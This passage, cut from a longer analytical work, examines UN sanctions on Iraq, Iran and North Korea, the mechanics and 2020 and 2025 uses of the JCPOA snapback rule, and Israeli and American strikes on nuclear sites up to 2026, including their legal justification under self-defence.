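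Biersteker, Eckert and colleagues (2018) point out in *UN targeted sanctions datasets (1991–2013)* that UN sanctions bind every state and serve as a basis for legitimising national and regional ones. Without the Council's resolutions on Iran, European governments might have found it harder to justify their own oil embargo. The UN's contribution may therefore lie partly in making other sanctions easier to justify. Trade statistics will not show that contribution separately, so subtracting the effects of American and European measures and crediting the UN with the rest would be a poor way to estimate its influence.

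The timing of events helps somewhat in separating the effect of UN sanctions from the effects of inspections and Western sanctions. In Iraq, UN sanctions stayed in place for several years after inspectors left, and in Iran, the main UN measures came well before the harshest Western ones.

### Iraq: constraint at a heavy price

The embargo of August 1990 was far broader than the targeted sanctions the Consortium studied. It stopped nearly all of Iraq's trade, including the oil exports that had earned most of its foreign income. Iraq did not begin to sell oil legally on a large scale until December 1996, under the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme. The proceeds went into a UN-controlled account. Saddam Hussein's government still made billions of dollars from smuggling and kickbacks, but it could not freely spend most of its oil revenue.

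Inspectors and bombing destroyed Iraq's nuclear plants, so sanctions had little to do with that. Their effect is easier to see between December 1998 and late 2002, when the Council's inspectors were out of the country. Saddam made no concerted attempt to restart the programme in those years, although he still wanted a nuclear capability. Fear of another American attack may also have held Iraq back, but it could not easily have rebuilt an enrichment industry without the money or imported equipment that sanctions restricted.

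Much of the harm from the sanctions on Iraq fell on civilians. Inflation destroyed the value of salaries, and most families came to depend on government rations. Two successive heads of the UN's humanitarian operation there resigned in protest, in 1998 and 2000.

The best-known estimate of the harm sanctions did in Iraq is probably wrong. A survey that UNICEF conducted with the Iraqi government in 1999 implied that about half a million more young children had died than earlier trends would have predicted. Surveys after the 2003 invasion found no such surge in child deaths, and in 2017 two researchers concluded that Iraqi officials had manipulated the 1999 data. The hardship was real, but there is no reliable count of the deaths it caused.

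The hardship did not weaken Saddam's hold on power. Biersteker and van Bergeijk use Iraq to illustrate how an authoritarian government can shift the losses onto its opponents and reward its supporters. Iraq is strong evidence against the common assumption that more economic pain will produce more political gain. *The effectiveness of United Nations targeted sanctions* (Biersteker, Tourinho and Eckert, 2016) traces much popular thinking about sanctions to that assumption.

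The Council's terms made matters worse by offering Iraq no partial relief for meeting its nuclear obligations. The Sanctions & Security Research Project lists failure to recognise partial compliance as one of the conditions in which UN sanctions are most likely to fail. Partly because of the suffering in Iraq, every set of sanctions the Council has imposed since 1994 has been targeted in some way.

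### Iran's turn in 2013

The Council's four rounds of sanctions did not persuade Iran to suspend enrichment. The bans on sensitive goods may have slowed the growth in the number of Iranian centrifuges, but they did not stop it.

The American and European measures of 2012 did far more economic damage. Iran's crude oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to little more than 1 million in 2013. By most estimates the economy shrank by 6 or 7 percent in the year to March 2013, and slightly again the year after. The currency lost about half its value, and inflation reached roughly 40 percent. Sanctions were only part of the cause, because President Ahmadinejad's government had already been fuelling inflation with household cash payments that it could not fully fund.

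In November 2013 Iran accepted an interim deal that froze much of its nuclear programme, and in July 2015 it agreed to the full deal. The obvious explanation is that losing oil income forced it to bargain. The timing fits, since the interim deal came less than two years after the oil and banking measures began, but almost seven years after the first UN sanctions.

A second explanation is the election of Hassan Rouhani, the former nuclear negotiator, as Iran's president in June 2013. *Sanctions, Statecraft, and Nuclear Proliferation* (2012), edited by Etel Solingen, helps connect his election to sanctions by examining who wins and loses inside a target country. Sanctions can hurt groups that want foreign trade, enrich those that profit from isolation, or turn the first group against the government's policy. Rouhani had campaigned on ending Iran's isolation, so the sanctions probably helped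 him win. But the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had the final say on nuclear policy, and Iranian and American officials had met secretly in Oman before the election.

American policy changed as well. For years Western governments had insisted that Iran stop enriching uranium, as the Council's resolutions required, and Iran had refused both before and after the sanctions. In the secret talks, American negotiators indicated that they could accept a limited enrichment programme under strict monitoring, and Iran could agree to that. The final agreement allowed Iran to keep enriching, so even this success fell short of what the Council had ordered.

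Iran may also have bargained from strength. By late 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, so it could give up many of them and still keep a working industry. Israel was threatening to bomb Iran's nuclear sites. Biersteker and van Bergeijk note that the European sanctions were partly a signal to allies, meant to keep them from using force. If so, the sanctions achieved one of their aims before Iran conceded anything.

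The best test of these explanations came after the United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran's oil exports fell below their 2013 level and its economy shrank again, but this time Iran expanded its enrichment, starting in 2019. Economic damage alone therefore does not explain Iran's turn in 2013. The damage gave Iran a strong reason to seek a deal, but the American concession on enrichment made a deal possible. Miller (2019) similarly called for prompt and meaningful relief once a proliferator agrees to a bargain. He also suggested putting the nuclear issue ahead of other disputes, instead of withholding relief until the target has changed its behaviour in many areas.

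The UN contributed to the 2013 result, but its role was secondary. The Security Council gave the campaign against Iran a legal basis and brought Russia and China into it, while the United States and the European Union imposed the measures that cut Iran's income.

### North Korea: the hard target

Stephan Haggard, a political scientist, and Marcus Noland, an economist, doubted that sanctions could force North Korea to disarm. In *Hard Target* (2016), they pointed out that the country's leaders had stayed in power through a famine in the 1990s, which Haggard and Noland estimated had killed between 600,000 and a million people. They thought foreign governments were unlikely to agree on sanctions nearly as painful, and that even if they did, the leaders could pass the suffering on to the population. They concluded that sanctions might work only if they narrowly targeted the leadership.

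*Hard Target* is nearly as doubtful about rewards as about sanctions. Offers of trade and investment appeal to a government that wants an open economy, but North Korean officials had described reform as "honey-coated poison". According to the Asian Review of Books, the book concludes that neither approach worked, though inducements did marginally better.

Haggard and Noland finished their manuscript before the Council imposed its toughest measures. By South Korean estimates, North Korea's exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to less than $250 million in 2018, and the economy shrank by 3.5 percent in 2017 and 4.1 percent in 2018. China accounted for about nine-tenths of North Korea's trade, so it must have carried out enough of the sanctions to make these declines possible.

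North Korea carried out all six of its nuclear tests before these measures had taken full effect, and it has not tested a nuclear device since the sixth, in September 2017. Sanctions should not get much credit for this, because North Korea kept making bomb material and resumed its long-range missile tests in 2022. Kim Jong Un declared his nuclear force complete in late 2017, so he may have had less need to test.

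Kim's offer at his second summit with Donald Trump, in Hanoi in February 2019, is better evidence that the sanctions hurt. He proposed to dismantle the Yongbyon nuclear complex if the United States would agree to lift most of the economic restrictions that the Council had adopted in 2016 and 2017. Trump refused because the deal would have left North Korea with its weapons and other enrichment sites. The sanctions had given Washington leverage, but the two leaders could not agree on how much North Korea should give up in return for relief.

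That leverage has since shrunk. According to the State Department, North Korea stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, which is not far below its entire export income in 2016. Russia now pays for North Korean shells and missiles with goods that include oil. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy grew by 3.7 percent in 2024, its fastest growth in eight years.

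## The snapback rule of 2015 and its use in 2025

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the others agreed to lift sanctions, including those in the Security Council's six resolutions on Iran.

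Western negotiators worried that Russia or China might block renewed sanctions if Iran later broke the agreement. Once the Council had terminated its sanctions, it could restore them only through a new resolution, which either country could veto. Both had threatened vetoes to weaken the earlier resolutions, and they would have more to lose from sanctions once their companies were trading with Iran again. The drafters therefore wrote a rule, known as snapback, under which Russia and China consented in advance to renewed sanctions.

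### The terms of the agreement

The main nuclear limits had different end dates:

| Subject | Limit on Iran | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | About 6,100 installed, down from 19,000, with 5,060 enriching | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | No more than 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kilograms | 15 years |
| Fordow | No enrichment | 15 years |
| Arak reactor | Redesign to produce much less plutonium | Permanent change |

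Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again, which gave inspectors wider access. The American ambassador, Samantha Power, told the Council that Iran had enough enriched uranium for ten weapons and would keep only a fraction of the amount needed for one. The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) includes her speech and the full text of resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal.

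Under resolution 2231, the old sanctions would end when the IAEA reported that Iran had carried out its first steps. The Agency reported this in January 2016. The resolution was to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the agreement took effect. Several of the nuclear limits would last another five years, but snapback would no longer be available to enforce them.

### Paragraphs 10 to 13

The rule takes up four paragraphs of the resolution:

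1. Paragraph 10 names the eight "JCPOA participants" and encourages them to settle disputes through the agreement's own procedures.
2. Under paragraph 11, a participant state can notify the Council of an issue that it believes is "significant non-performance". The Council must then vote within 30 days on a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member submits a draft within ten days, the Council's president must.
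3. Under paragraph 12, if the Council does not adopt that draft, the six old resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.
4. Paragraph 13 allows the state that gave notice to stop the process by telling the Council that the issue has been resolved.

Snapback required only that one participant state believed Iran was in breach; neither the IAEA's Board nor the Council had to make a finding. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* reported in 2025 that the Council had determined that Iran was in breach, but the rule did not require such a determination. The rule also made snapback broader than a referral, because Iran could face the old sanctions for exceeding the JCPOA's enrichment limit without breaking its safeguards agreement, which sets no such limit.

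Under the JCPOA, a participant with a complaint could take it to a Joint Commission of all the parties before notifying the Council. The commission had up to 35 days to resolve the complaint, with the option of involving foreign ministers and an advisory board (Security Council Report, 2025). A state that then went to the Council was supposed to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust this process. Paragraph 11 of the resolution does not mention that condition, and the omission became important in 2025.

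The rule favoured the states that had lifted sanctions. If one of them failed to deliver the promised relief, Iran could complain to the Joint Commission, but a notice to the Council would only have restored the sanctions on Iran. Iran's practical remedy was to stop complying, and in paragraph 13 the Council noted Iran's statement that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to do so. The rule also protected companies from penalties for business that had been lawful before the sanctions returned.

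### The same votes under two rules

The Council's vote of 19 September 2025 on whether to continue sanctions relief for Iran shows how much the wording of the question matters. Mishra reports in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* that Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue relief. Nine members voted against it, including three permanent members (France, the United Kingdom and the United States) and six elected ones (Denmark, Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Somalia). Guyana and South Korea abstained.

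Suppose that these governments had instead voted on an ordinary resolution to impose the same sanctions, and that each had taken the same side.

| | Ordinary resolution | Snapback |
|---|---|---|
| Question put to the vote | Should the sanctions be imposed? | Should the sanctions stay lifted? |
| In favour | 9 | 4 |
| Against | 4, including China and Russia | 9, including France, the UK and the US |
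| Abstaining | 2 | 2 |
| Nine votes in favour? | Yes | No |
| Vetoed? | Yes, by two permanent members | No, because it falls short of nine votes anyway |
| Consequence when the draft fails | Iran stays free of the sanctions | The sanctions return |

When the Security Council votes on imposing sanctions on Iran, a veto blocks them, which helps Iran's friends. The snapback rule reverses this effect. After a snapback notice, sanctions return unless the Council adopts a resolution to prevent it, so vetoing that resolution helps Iran's accusers.

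France, Britain and the United States did not need their vetoes on 19 September, because the draft resolution to continue sanctions relief fell five votes short. But any one of them could have restored the sanctions alone by vetoing it, even if the other fourteen members had voted for it. Restoring them by an ordinary vote would have required all nine members that supported sanctions, so losing Somalia or Panama would have defeated the sanctions even without a veto.

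The comparison assumes that a government unwilling to extend relief would also vote for sanctions, but some smaller countries might have preferred to abstain on a new resolution.

China and Russia both voted for resolution 2231 (UN Security Council, 2015). They could have vetoed it, but they wanted the agreement, and the Western powers were unlikely to lift sanctions without a way to restore them. China and Russia also gave up their veto over restoring sanctions only until October 2025, after which any new sanctions on Iran would again need their consent. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, told the Council in 2015 that the agreement had "reliable filters" for resolving disputes. Under paragraph 27 of the resolution, the JCPOA's provisions set no precedent for other countries.

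### The American attempt of 2020

President Trump withdrew the United States from the JCPOA in May 2018 in a memorandum titled "Ceasing U.S. Participation" and restored American sanctions. Iran kept to the deal's limits for about a year, then began to exceed them.

The Council's arms embargo on Iran was due to end in October 2020. On 14 August that year the United States proposed an extension, but the Dominican Republic was the only other member to vote for it. China and Russia voted against, and eleven members abstained. Six days later Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state, gave the Council a snapback notice.

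Pompeo relied on paragraph 10, which lists the United States as a participant. He argued that because the Council had never amended that list, the United States kept the right to give notice even after announcing the end of its participation in the agreement. Most other members answered that the list recorded who was taking part in 2015, and that after its announcement the United States was no longer a participant and could not use a right reserved for participants.

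The American reading had some basis, because a definition in a Council resolution normally stands until the Council changes it. But paragraphs 10 and 13 treat the notifying state as a participant in a working agreement, one that should try to resolve the problem with Iran and can call off the process if the problem is resolved. The United States had no commitments left under the agreement that it could offer to resume or suspend. Its memorandum also made it hard to argue that the United States was still taking part.

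Thirteen of the fifteen members told the Council's president that the notice had no effect. They included Britain, France and Germany, which agreed with Washington that Iran was breaking the limits. Indonesia, president in August, said it could not act further without consensus, as did Niger, president in September. On 19 September, the United States declared the sanctions restored. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he could not act while it was uncertain whether the process had begun, so the UN did not revive the old sanctions lists or the committee that had managed them. President Biden's administration withdrew the notice in February 2021.

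No court ruled on the American claim, which failed because nearly everyone whose cooperation it needed refused to recognise it. Paragraph 12 restores sanctions automatically after a valid notice, but the resolution does not specify who decides whether a notice is valid.

### The notice of 28 August 2025

By 2025 Iran was far beyond the JCPOA's limits. According to IAEA figures, it had 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites that June. Uranium at that level needs little further enrichment to become weapons-grade. After the attacks Iran stopped cooperating with the Agency, so inspectors could not check what had happened to the uranium.

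By August 2025, the E3 (France, Germany and Britain) had little time left to use snapback. Their foreign ministers reminded the UN that month that resolution 2231 would expire on 18 October, in a letter the British government published as *Iran nuclear* (2025). Russia was due to take over the Council's presidency in October, and Security Council Report noted that a notice by the end of August would allow the process to finish before then. The experience of 2020 gave the E3 good reason to avoid a hostile president.

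France, Germany and the United Kingdom offered to extend the deadline if Iran returned to negotiations, complied with safeguards, and took action on its highly enriched uranium (Davenport, 2025, *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*). On 25 August, Russia circulated its own draft for a six-month extension, but the draft did not mention Iran's safeguards obligations. European and Iranian diplomats met in Geneva the same day without reaching agreement. Iran then let inspectors back into the Bushehr power reactor, which the attacks had not hit.

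The E3 gave notice on 28 August. In the notification, published by Iran Watch, the E3 (2025) wrote that each country was acting "individually in our national capacity". This was a sensible precaution, because paragraph 11 gives the right to give notice to a participant state, and one valid notice was enough. Germany could give notice even though it had no seat on the Council at the time.

### Thirty days of bargaining

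On 9 September Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, and the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, agreed in Cairo on how inspections might resume. They did not publish the text. Grossi said it gave a clear understanding of the inspection procedures, but Araghchi said the nature of access still had to be discussed. The Europeans thought the agreement insufficient because it set no dates for visits to the bombed sites.

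South Korea, as Council president, put the draft resolution required by paragraph 11 to the vote on 19 September. Russia raised a point of order, arguing that the E3 had no right to invoke the rule, but the vote went ahead and the draft failed by four votes to nine, with two abstentions.

Russia and China tried again on 26 September with a draft that would have extended the JCPOA and resolution 2231 until the following April. It failed by the same count, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025). The American delegate, Dorothy Shea, said the draft would have spared Iran any accountability. The Russian delegate, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said the vote showed that Western talk of diplomacy had been "mere noise".

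The sides still disagree about why the last talks failed. *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) reports the E3's complaint that Iran did not engage seriously with their offer. Araghchi said he had made progress with France on a framework, but France could not get American approval for it. Without a published text, it is impossible to tell how close the sides came to a deal. But the E3 wanted Iran to resume talks with the United States, which Iran could not do alone. The United States was then demanding that Iran dismantle its entire enrichment program, and Iran refused.

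The six resolutions, with their arms embargo, asset freezes and ban on enrichment, took effect again at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September, the thirtieth day after the notice. It was midnight GMT, so news reports date the restoration to either 27 or 28 September.

### The case that snapback was void

Iran, Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned at all. Their main arguments concern the E3's procedure and the E3's own conduct.

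The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) said on the day of the notice that the E3 had violated the JCPOA's dispute mechanism, and Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told the Council that the E3 had failed to follow it. The E3 had in fact started that mechanism in January 2020, and the parties had extended its deadlines without settling the complaint. Britain's ambassador, Barbara Woodward, replied to Nebenzia that the resolution required only a notification by a participant state.

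The text supports Woodward's position. Paragraph 10 "encourages" participants to use the JCPOA's procedures, while paragraphs 11 and 12 contain binding decisions under Article 41 of the UN Charter that do not depend on the dispute mechanism. Under the JCPOA, a complainant is expected to try to exhaust that mechanism, so Iran had some basis for its objection, although five years was a long time to wait for a process designed to take 35 days.

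Araghchi told the Council in July that the E3 had forfeited their status as participants through "flagrant violations" of their own commitments. Russia had made a similar point against Washington in 2020, citing a 1971 International Court of Justice opinion that a party which disowns or fails to fulfil its obligations cannot keep the rights that come with them. China, Iran and Russia's *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (2025) used the same reasoning in saying that the E3 had stopped performing their commitments.

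The accusation was partly true. European companies largely left Iran after American sanctions returned in 2018, and European governments could not keep them there. In October 2023 the E3 and the European Union also kept missile and nuclear sanctions that they were due to lift under the JCPOA, citing Iran's breaches. Iran said its breaches were a response to the American withdrawal and Europe's failure to make up for it.

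Iran's objection, though, is more persuasive as a complaint about fairness than as a reading of the resolution. It is hard to equate the E3 with the United States, which had announced that it was leaving. The E3 stayed on the Joint Commission and continued to call themselves participants, and the other parties kept meeting them there. If a disputed breach were enough to cancel the right to give notice, the accused state could always block snapback by making an accusation of its own.

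### Did resolution 2231 end on 18 October?

China, Iran and Russia also maintain that resolution 2231 expired on schedule. Under paragraph 8, all the resolution's provisions end on the scheduled expiry date, the earlier resolutions no longer apply, and the Council finishes its consideration of Iran's nuclear programme.

But under paragraph 9, this ending "shall not occur" if the old resolutions have already returned through snapback, and paragraph 12 cancels paragraph 8 when they do. Whether the resolution expired therefore depends entirely on whether the E3's notice was valid. If it was, snapback cancelled the expiry clause three weeks before it was due to take effect on 18 October; if not, the resolution and the old sanctions both ended that day.

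In a letter to the Council, the E3 (2025) rejected both claims, saying they had followed the procedure "to the letter" and that the old sanctions lists were back online. They cited Article 25 of the UN Charter, which obliges every member to carry out the Council's decisions. In a statement quoted by Rudaw (2025), the US State Department likewise said the restoration had completed the process begun on 28 August.

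In 2020 Secretary-General Guterres declined to revive the sanctions lists, and successive Security Council presidents refused to proceed. In 2025 South Korea called the required vote, only four Council members supported continued sanctions relief, and the UN restored the lists. These actions are good evidence that the UN as an institution accepted the restoration, although no court has ruled on it.

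### Law without cooperation

Snapback worked as its drafters intended. The sanctions returned despite the opposition of two permanent members, who could have vetoed an ordinary resolution.

The restoration had practical effects where governments accepted it. The European Union reimposed its own oil embargo and its restrictions on Iran's central bank. Turkey, which had voted against the last of the six resolutions in 2010, froze the assets of listed Iranian people and organisations. The restoration changed less for the United States because American sanctions had been in force since 2018.

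According to JURIST, Russia and China said they would keep trading with Iran, particularly in energy and defence. The old resolutions mostly did not cover their energy trade, because both countries had insisted in 2010 on leaving oil out. But on the E3's reading, Russia could not lawfully buy arms from Iran or sell it tanks and combat aircraft.

Snapback had reversed the effect of the veto only for the decision to restore sanctions. The Council would need a new resolution to punish a state for ignoring them, and Russia or China could veto it. The Council's sanctions committee would need consensus to add names to the sanctions lists, and Russia and China kept the committee from resuming work.

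The E3 also gave up their leverage when they triggered snapback. While it was still a threat, Iran had readmitted inspectors to Bushehr and signed the Cairo arrangement. After the sanctions returned, Iran said it would suspend that arrangement, though President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would stay in the NPT. But the threat would have expired within weeks anyway unless all five permanent members had been willing to accept an extension.

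The restored resolutions again required Iran to stop enriching uranium. Iran did not appear to be enriching any at the time, because the June attacks had damaged its plants, but it said it would not give up enrichment in any deal.

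## Military strikes on nuclear sites, 1981 to 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants before the Council's sanctions prohibiting enrichment returned in September 2025. Neither country asked the Council for permission. Israel had also bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without asking, because it did not trust inspectors or diplomats to stop the reactors in time.

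### Osirak

Iraq bought the Osirak reactor from France in the 1970s and placed it under IAEA safeguards. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, before it had started up, and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, called the raid self-defence. He said Iraq intended to use the reactor to make bombs, and that attacking it after it had started up could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

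The Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 487 on 19 June 1981. It strongly condemned Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a clear violation of the UN Charter and a serious threat to the IAEA safeguards system. It also recognised Iraq's claim to compensation and called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under safeguards. Israel did not pay compensation or comply with the call for safeguards. The resolution contained no sanctions because the United States had made that a condition of its support.

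The raid removed Iraq's easiest route to plutonium, but Iraq then worked harder on a bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the attack and began a secret one because of it. That programme, which the IAEA discovered in 1991, relied on enriching uranium, a slower and more difficult route.

Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 war, later thanked the Israeli air force commander for making his job easier. He had a point, because Iraq had no working reactor at Osirak when it invaded Kuwait. But the nuclear programme Iraq pursued after the raid ended only with the war and the inspections that followed.

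### Al Kibar

In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb Syria's undeclared reactor at Dair Alzour, also known as Al Kibar. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he refused because American intelligence was confident that the building was a reactor but not that Syria had a weapons programme. He preferred to expose the reactor and demand that Syria dismantle it. Olmert did not want to wait, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September.

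The Council did nothing. Syria complained that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace but did not admit to having a reactor, and Israel did not officially acknowledge the attack until 2018. This silence made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

The IAEA received the American evidence in April 2008, seven months after Israel bombed the Syrian site. Mohamed ElBaradei criticised Israel for bombing it before his inspectors could examine it, and the United States for withholding its information. When the inspectors arrived that June, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building there.

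Al Kibar is nevertheless the strongest example in favor of preventive strikes. Syria had depended on North Korea for the reactor, and nobody has found evidence that Syria tried to build another. A civil war began there in 2011, and in 2014 the Islamic State group captured much of the province around the site.

### The bombing of Iran in June 2025

Iran had no single site whose destruction would end its nuclear programme. Israel began attacking Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's Board found the country in non-compliance, and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States joined the attacks with bombers carrying very heavy bombs that could reach deeper underground than Israel's. It hit Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, as the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (5)* (2025) confirmed. The attacks ended on 24 June.

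The Agency assessed the damage from commercial satellite pictures. The table uses the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

| Site | Work done there | Damage, as the IAEA assessed it | Inspectors' last access before the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, main plant | Enrichment to 5 percent | Extensive, with signs of direct hits on the underground halls | 27 May 2025 |
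| Natanz, pilot plant | Enrichment to 60 percent | Part above ground destroyed, part below extensively damaged | 11 June 2025 |
| Fordow | Enrichment to 60 percent | Probably "very significant" | 10 June 2025 |
| Isfahan, conversion plant | Chemical processing of uranium | Damaged, including the area for making uranium metal | 21 May 2025 |
| Khondab, near Arak | Unfinished heavy-water reactor | Hit; it held no nuclear material | 14 May 2025 |
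| Karaj and Tehran workshops | Centrifuge parts | Two buildings destroyed at Karaj, one hit in Tehran | February 2021 |

Estimates of the delay varied widely. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment sites. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, but the next week the Pentagon's spokesman said it was closer to two years. The IAEA's Rafael Grossi thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. The estimates differed partly because they were for different things. Running a few centrifuges takes much less time than rebuilding an industry that had more than 20,000 of them.

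Iran does not seem to have started rebuilding. On 27 October 2026 Grossi told the Security Council that the Agency had seen no repair or reconstruction at any damaged facility since June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026). But satellite images cannot show the inside of tunnels, and the Agency does not know what Iran may have built elsewhere.

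### The missing uranium

Before the attacks, the Agency had verified all but 8 of Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and it estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. Grossi said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, and the Agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material (Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026)). By December 2026, no inspector had seen the stock for about a year and a half.

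The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* noted that the uranium probably survived. On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials. Grossi replied that Iran must declare any transfer. In March 2026 he said the Agency believed that a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, according to Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran*. A month earlier, the Agency had told Iran that satellite pictures showed regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance, and had asked without success to inspect the tunnels.

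The bombing also prevented an inspection of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the Agency about it on 12 June 2025 and agreed to let inspectors visit the next day, but the Agency cancelled the visit when the attacks began. Iran later said the plant had been among the targets. In November 2026 the Agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

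Some gaps in the Agency's knowledge of Iran's nuclear program predate the strikes. Iran had barred inspectors from its centrifuge workshops since February 2021, and in June 2022 it removed the monitoring equipment installed under the JCPOA. The Agency therefore already did not know how many spare centrifuges Iran had.

After the attacks the Agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July 2025 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. Iran later reopened some undamaged sites, but it formally ended the Cairo arrangement on inspections in November 2025, on the day the Board passed a resolution demanding more reports on its programme. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) shows that by late February 2026 inspectors had been to 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities, but to none of the bombed ones.

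### What the 2026 war hit

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, one day after the Agency sent that February report to the Board. Early accounts of damage to nuclear sites conflicted. On 2 March Grossi told the Board he had no indication that any nuclear installation had been hit. Minutes later Iran's ambassador to the Agency, Reza Najafi, told reporters that Natanz had been attacked the day before, as Newsmax's *IAEA Disputes Iran Claim Nuclear Site Was Struck* (2026) reported.

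Najafi was right about Natanz. On 3 March the Agency examined new satellite pictures and found damage to the entrance buildings of the underground enrichment plant. It saw no further damage to the plant itself, which the strikes of 2025 had already wrecked (Kraev, 2026, *IAEA Says Recent Damage Seen To Natanz Entrance Buildings, No Radiological Impact*). Reports that relied only on Grossi's statement of 2 March were out of date by the next day.

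The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), dated 4 June, gives a fuller list:

- **Natanz:** after Iran reported further attacks in March, the Agency saw damage to more buildings, none of them used for nuclear work.
- **Bushehr:** Iran reported attacks on the site of its power reactor four times between 4 March and 27 April. The Agency saw a damaged structure about 350 metres from the reactor.
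- **Khondab:** the heavy-water production plant suffered severe damage in late March. The Agency does not class it as a nuclear facility.

In July Trump declared a ceasefire over, and American strikes resumed (RFE/RL's *US Strikes Targets In Iran Hours After Trump Vows To Hit 'Hard'*). Iran said that month that the strikes had hit its unfinished power plant at Darkhovin (Naharnet's *Iran calls on IAEA to condemn strikes on under-construction nuclear site*, 2026). The Agency had reported in February that the plant was in the early stages of construction and held no nuclear material. Iran counts 17 waves of American and Israeli strikes on safeguarded sites in 2025 and 2026 (Iran Daily's *US, Israel to blame for war crimes*).

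On the Agency's evidence, the 2026 war did much less new damage to Iran's nuclear programme than the twelve-day war of June 2025. But it ended most of the access the inspectors had regained. Between 28 February and mid-November they inspected only Bushehr, in early June and again in September.

### Self-defence and its limits

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another unless the Security Council authorises it or they are acting in self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also strike first against an imminent attack. They often cite a test that the American secretary of state Daniel Webster set out in the 1840s, under which the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

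In the 1981 debate on Osirak, the British ambassador used almost the same words to say there was no such necessity. The American ambassador said Israel had broken the Charter only because it had not exhausted peaceful means, which left open whether a later strike might be lawful.

Israel told the Council in June 2025 that it had acted against an imminent and existential threat, and the United States said it was acting in collective self-defense of Israel. Their defenders argue that Webster's test makes little sense for nuclear weapons. They say it is too late to stop a hostile state once it has a bomb on a missile, so a threat should count as imminent when the last chance to act arrives. They add that Iran had fired hundreds of missiles and drones at Israel in 2024 and that the two countries were already in an armed conflict.

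Most international lawyers who commented rejected these arguments. Iran could have made a bomb fairly quickly, but American intelligence had told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building one. Before it could attack Israel with a nuclear weapon, Iran would have had to decide to make one, finish it and decide to use it. If the ability to build a bomb justified an attack, many states could lawfully bomb a rival's enrichment plant. The exchanges of 2024 had also ended nearly eight months before Israel struck, and American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days after the strike.

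Critics sometimes give the "last chance" argument too little weight, because nobody can expect a government to wait for a nuclear attack. But the argument requires good evidence that the other side intends to attack and that no other means of preventing it will work. Neither Israel nor the United States published such evidence in 2025.

Their case was weaker still in 2026. American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva on 26 February, with Grossi present, and planned technical talks in Vienna for the week after the attack. Trump had been saying for eight months that the first strikes had destroyed the programme. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, wrote in testimony to Congress that year that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued instead that Washington had to act before Israel attacked and Iran retaliated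 against Americans. That is an odd claim of self-defence, since an American ally would have started the fighting.

The IAEA's General Conference declared in resolutions of 1985 and 1990 that any armed attack on nuclear facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes" violates the UN Charter, international law and the Agency's Statute. Grossi cited both resolutions on 13 June 2025. But General Conference resolutions, unlike Security Council decisions, do not bind states, and an attacker can always claim that the facility was not peaceful.

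The Security Council could condemn Israel in 1981 because the United States agreed. In 2025 and 2026 the United States was one of the attackers and could veto any resolution condemning the strikes.

### Time gained, inspection lost

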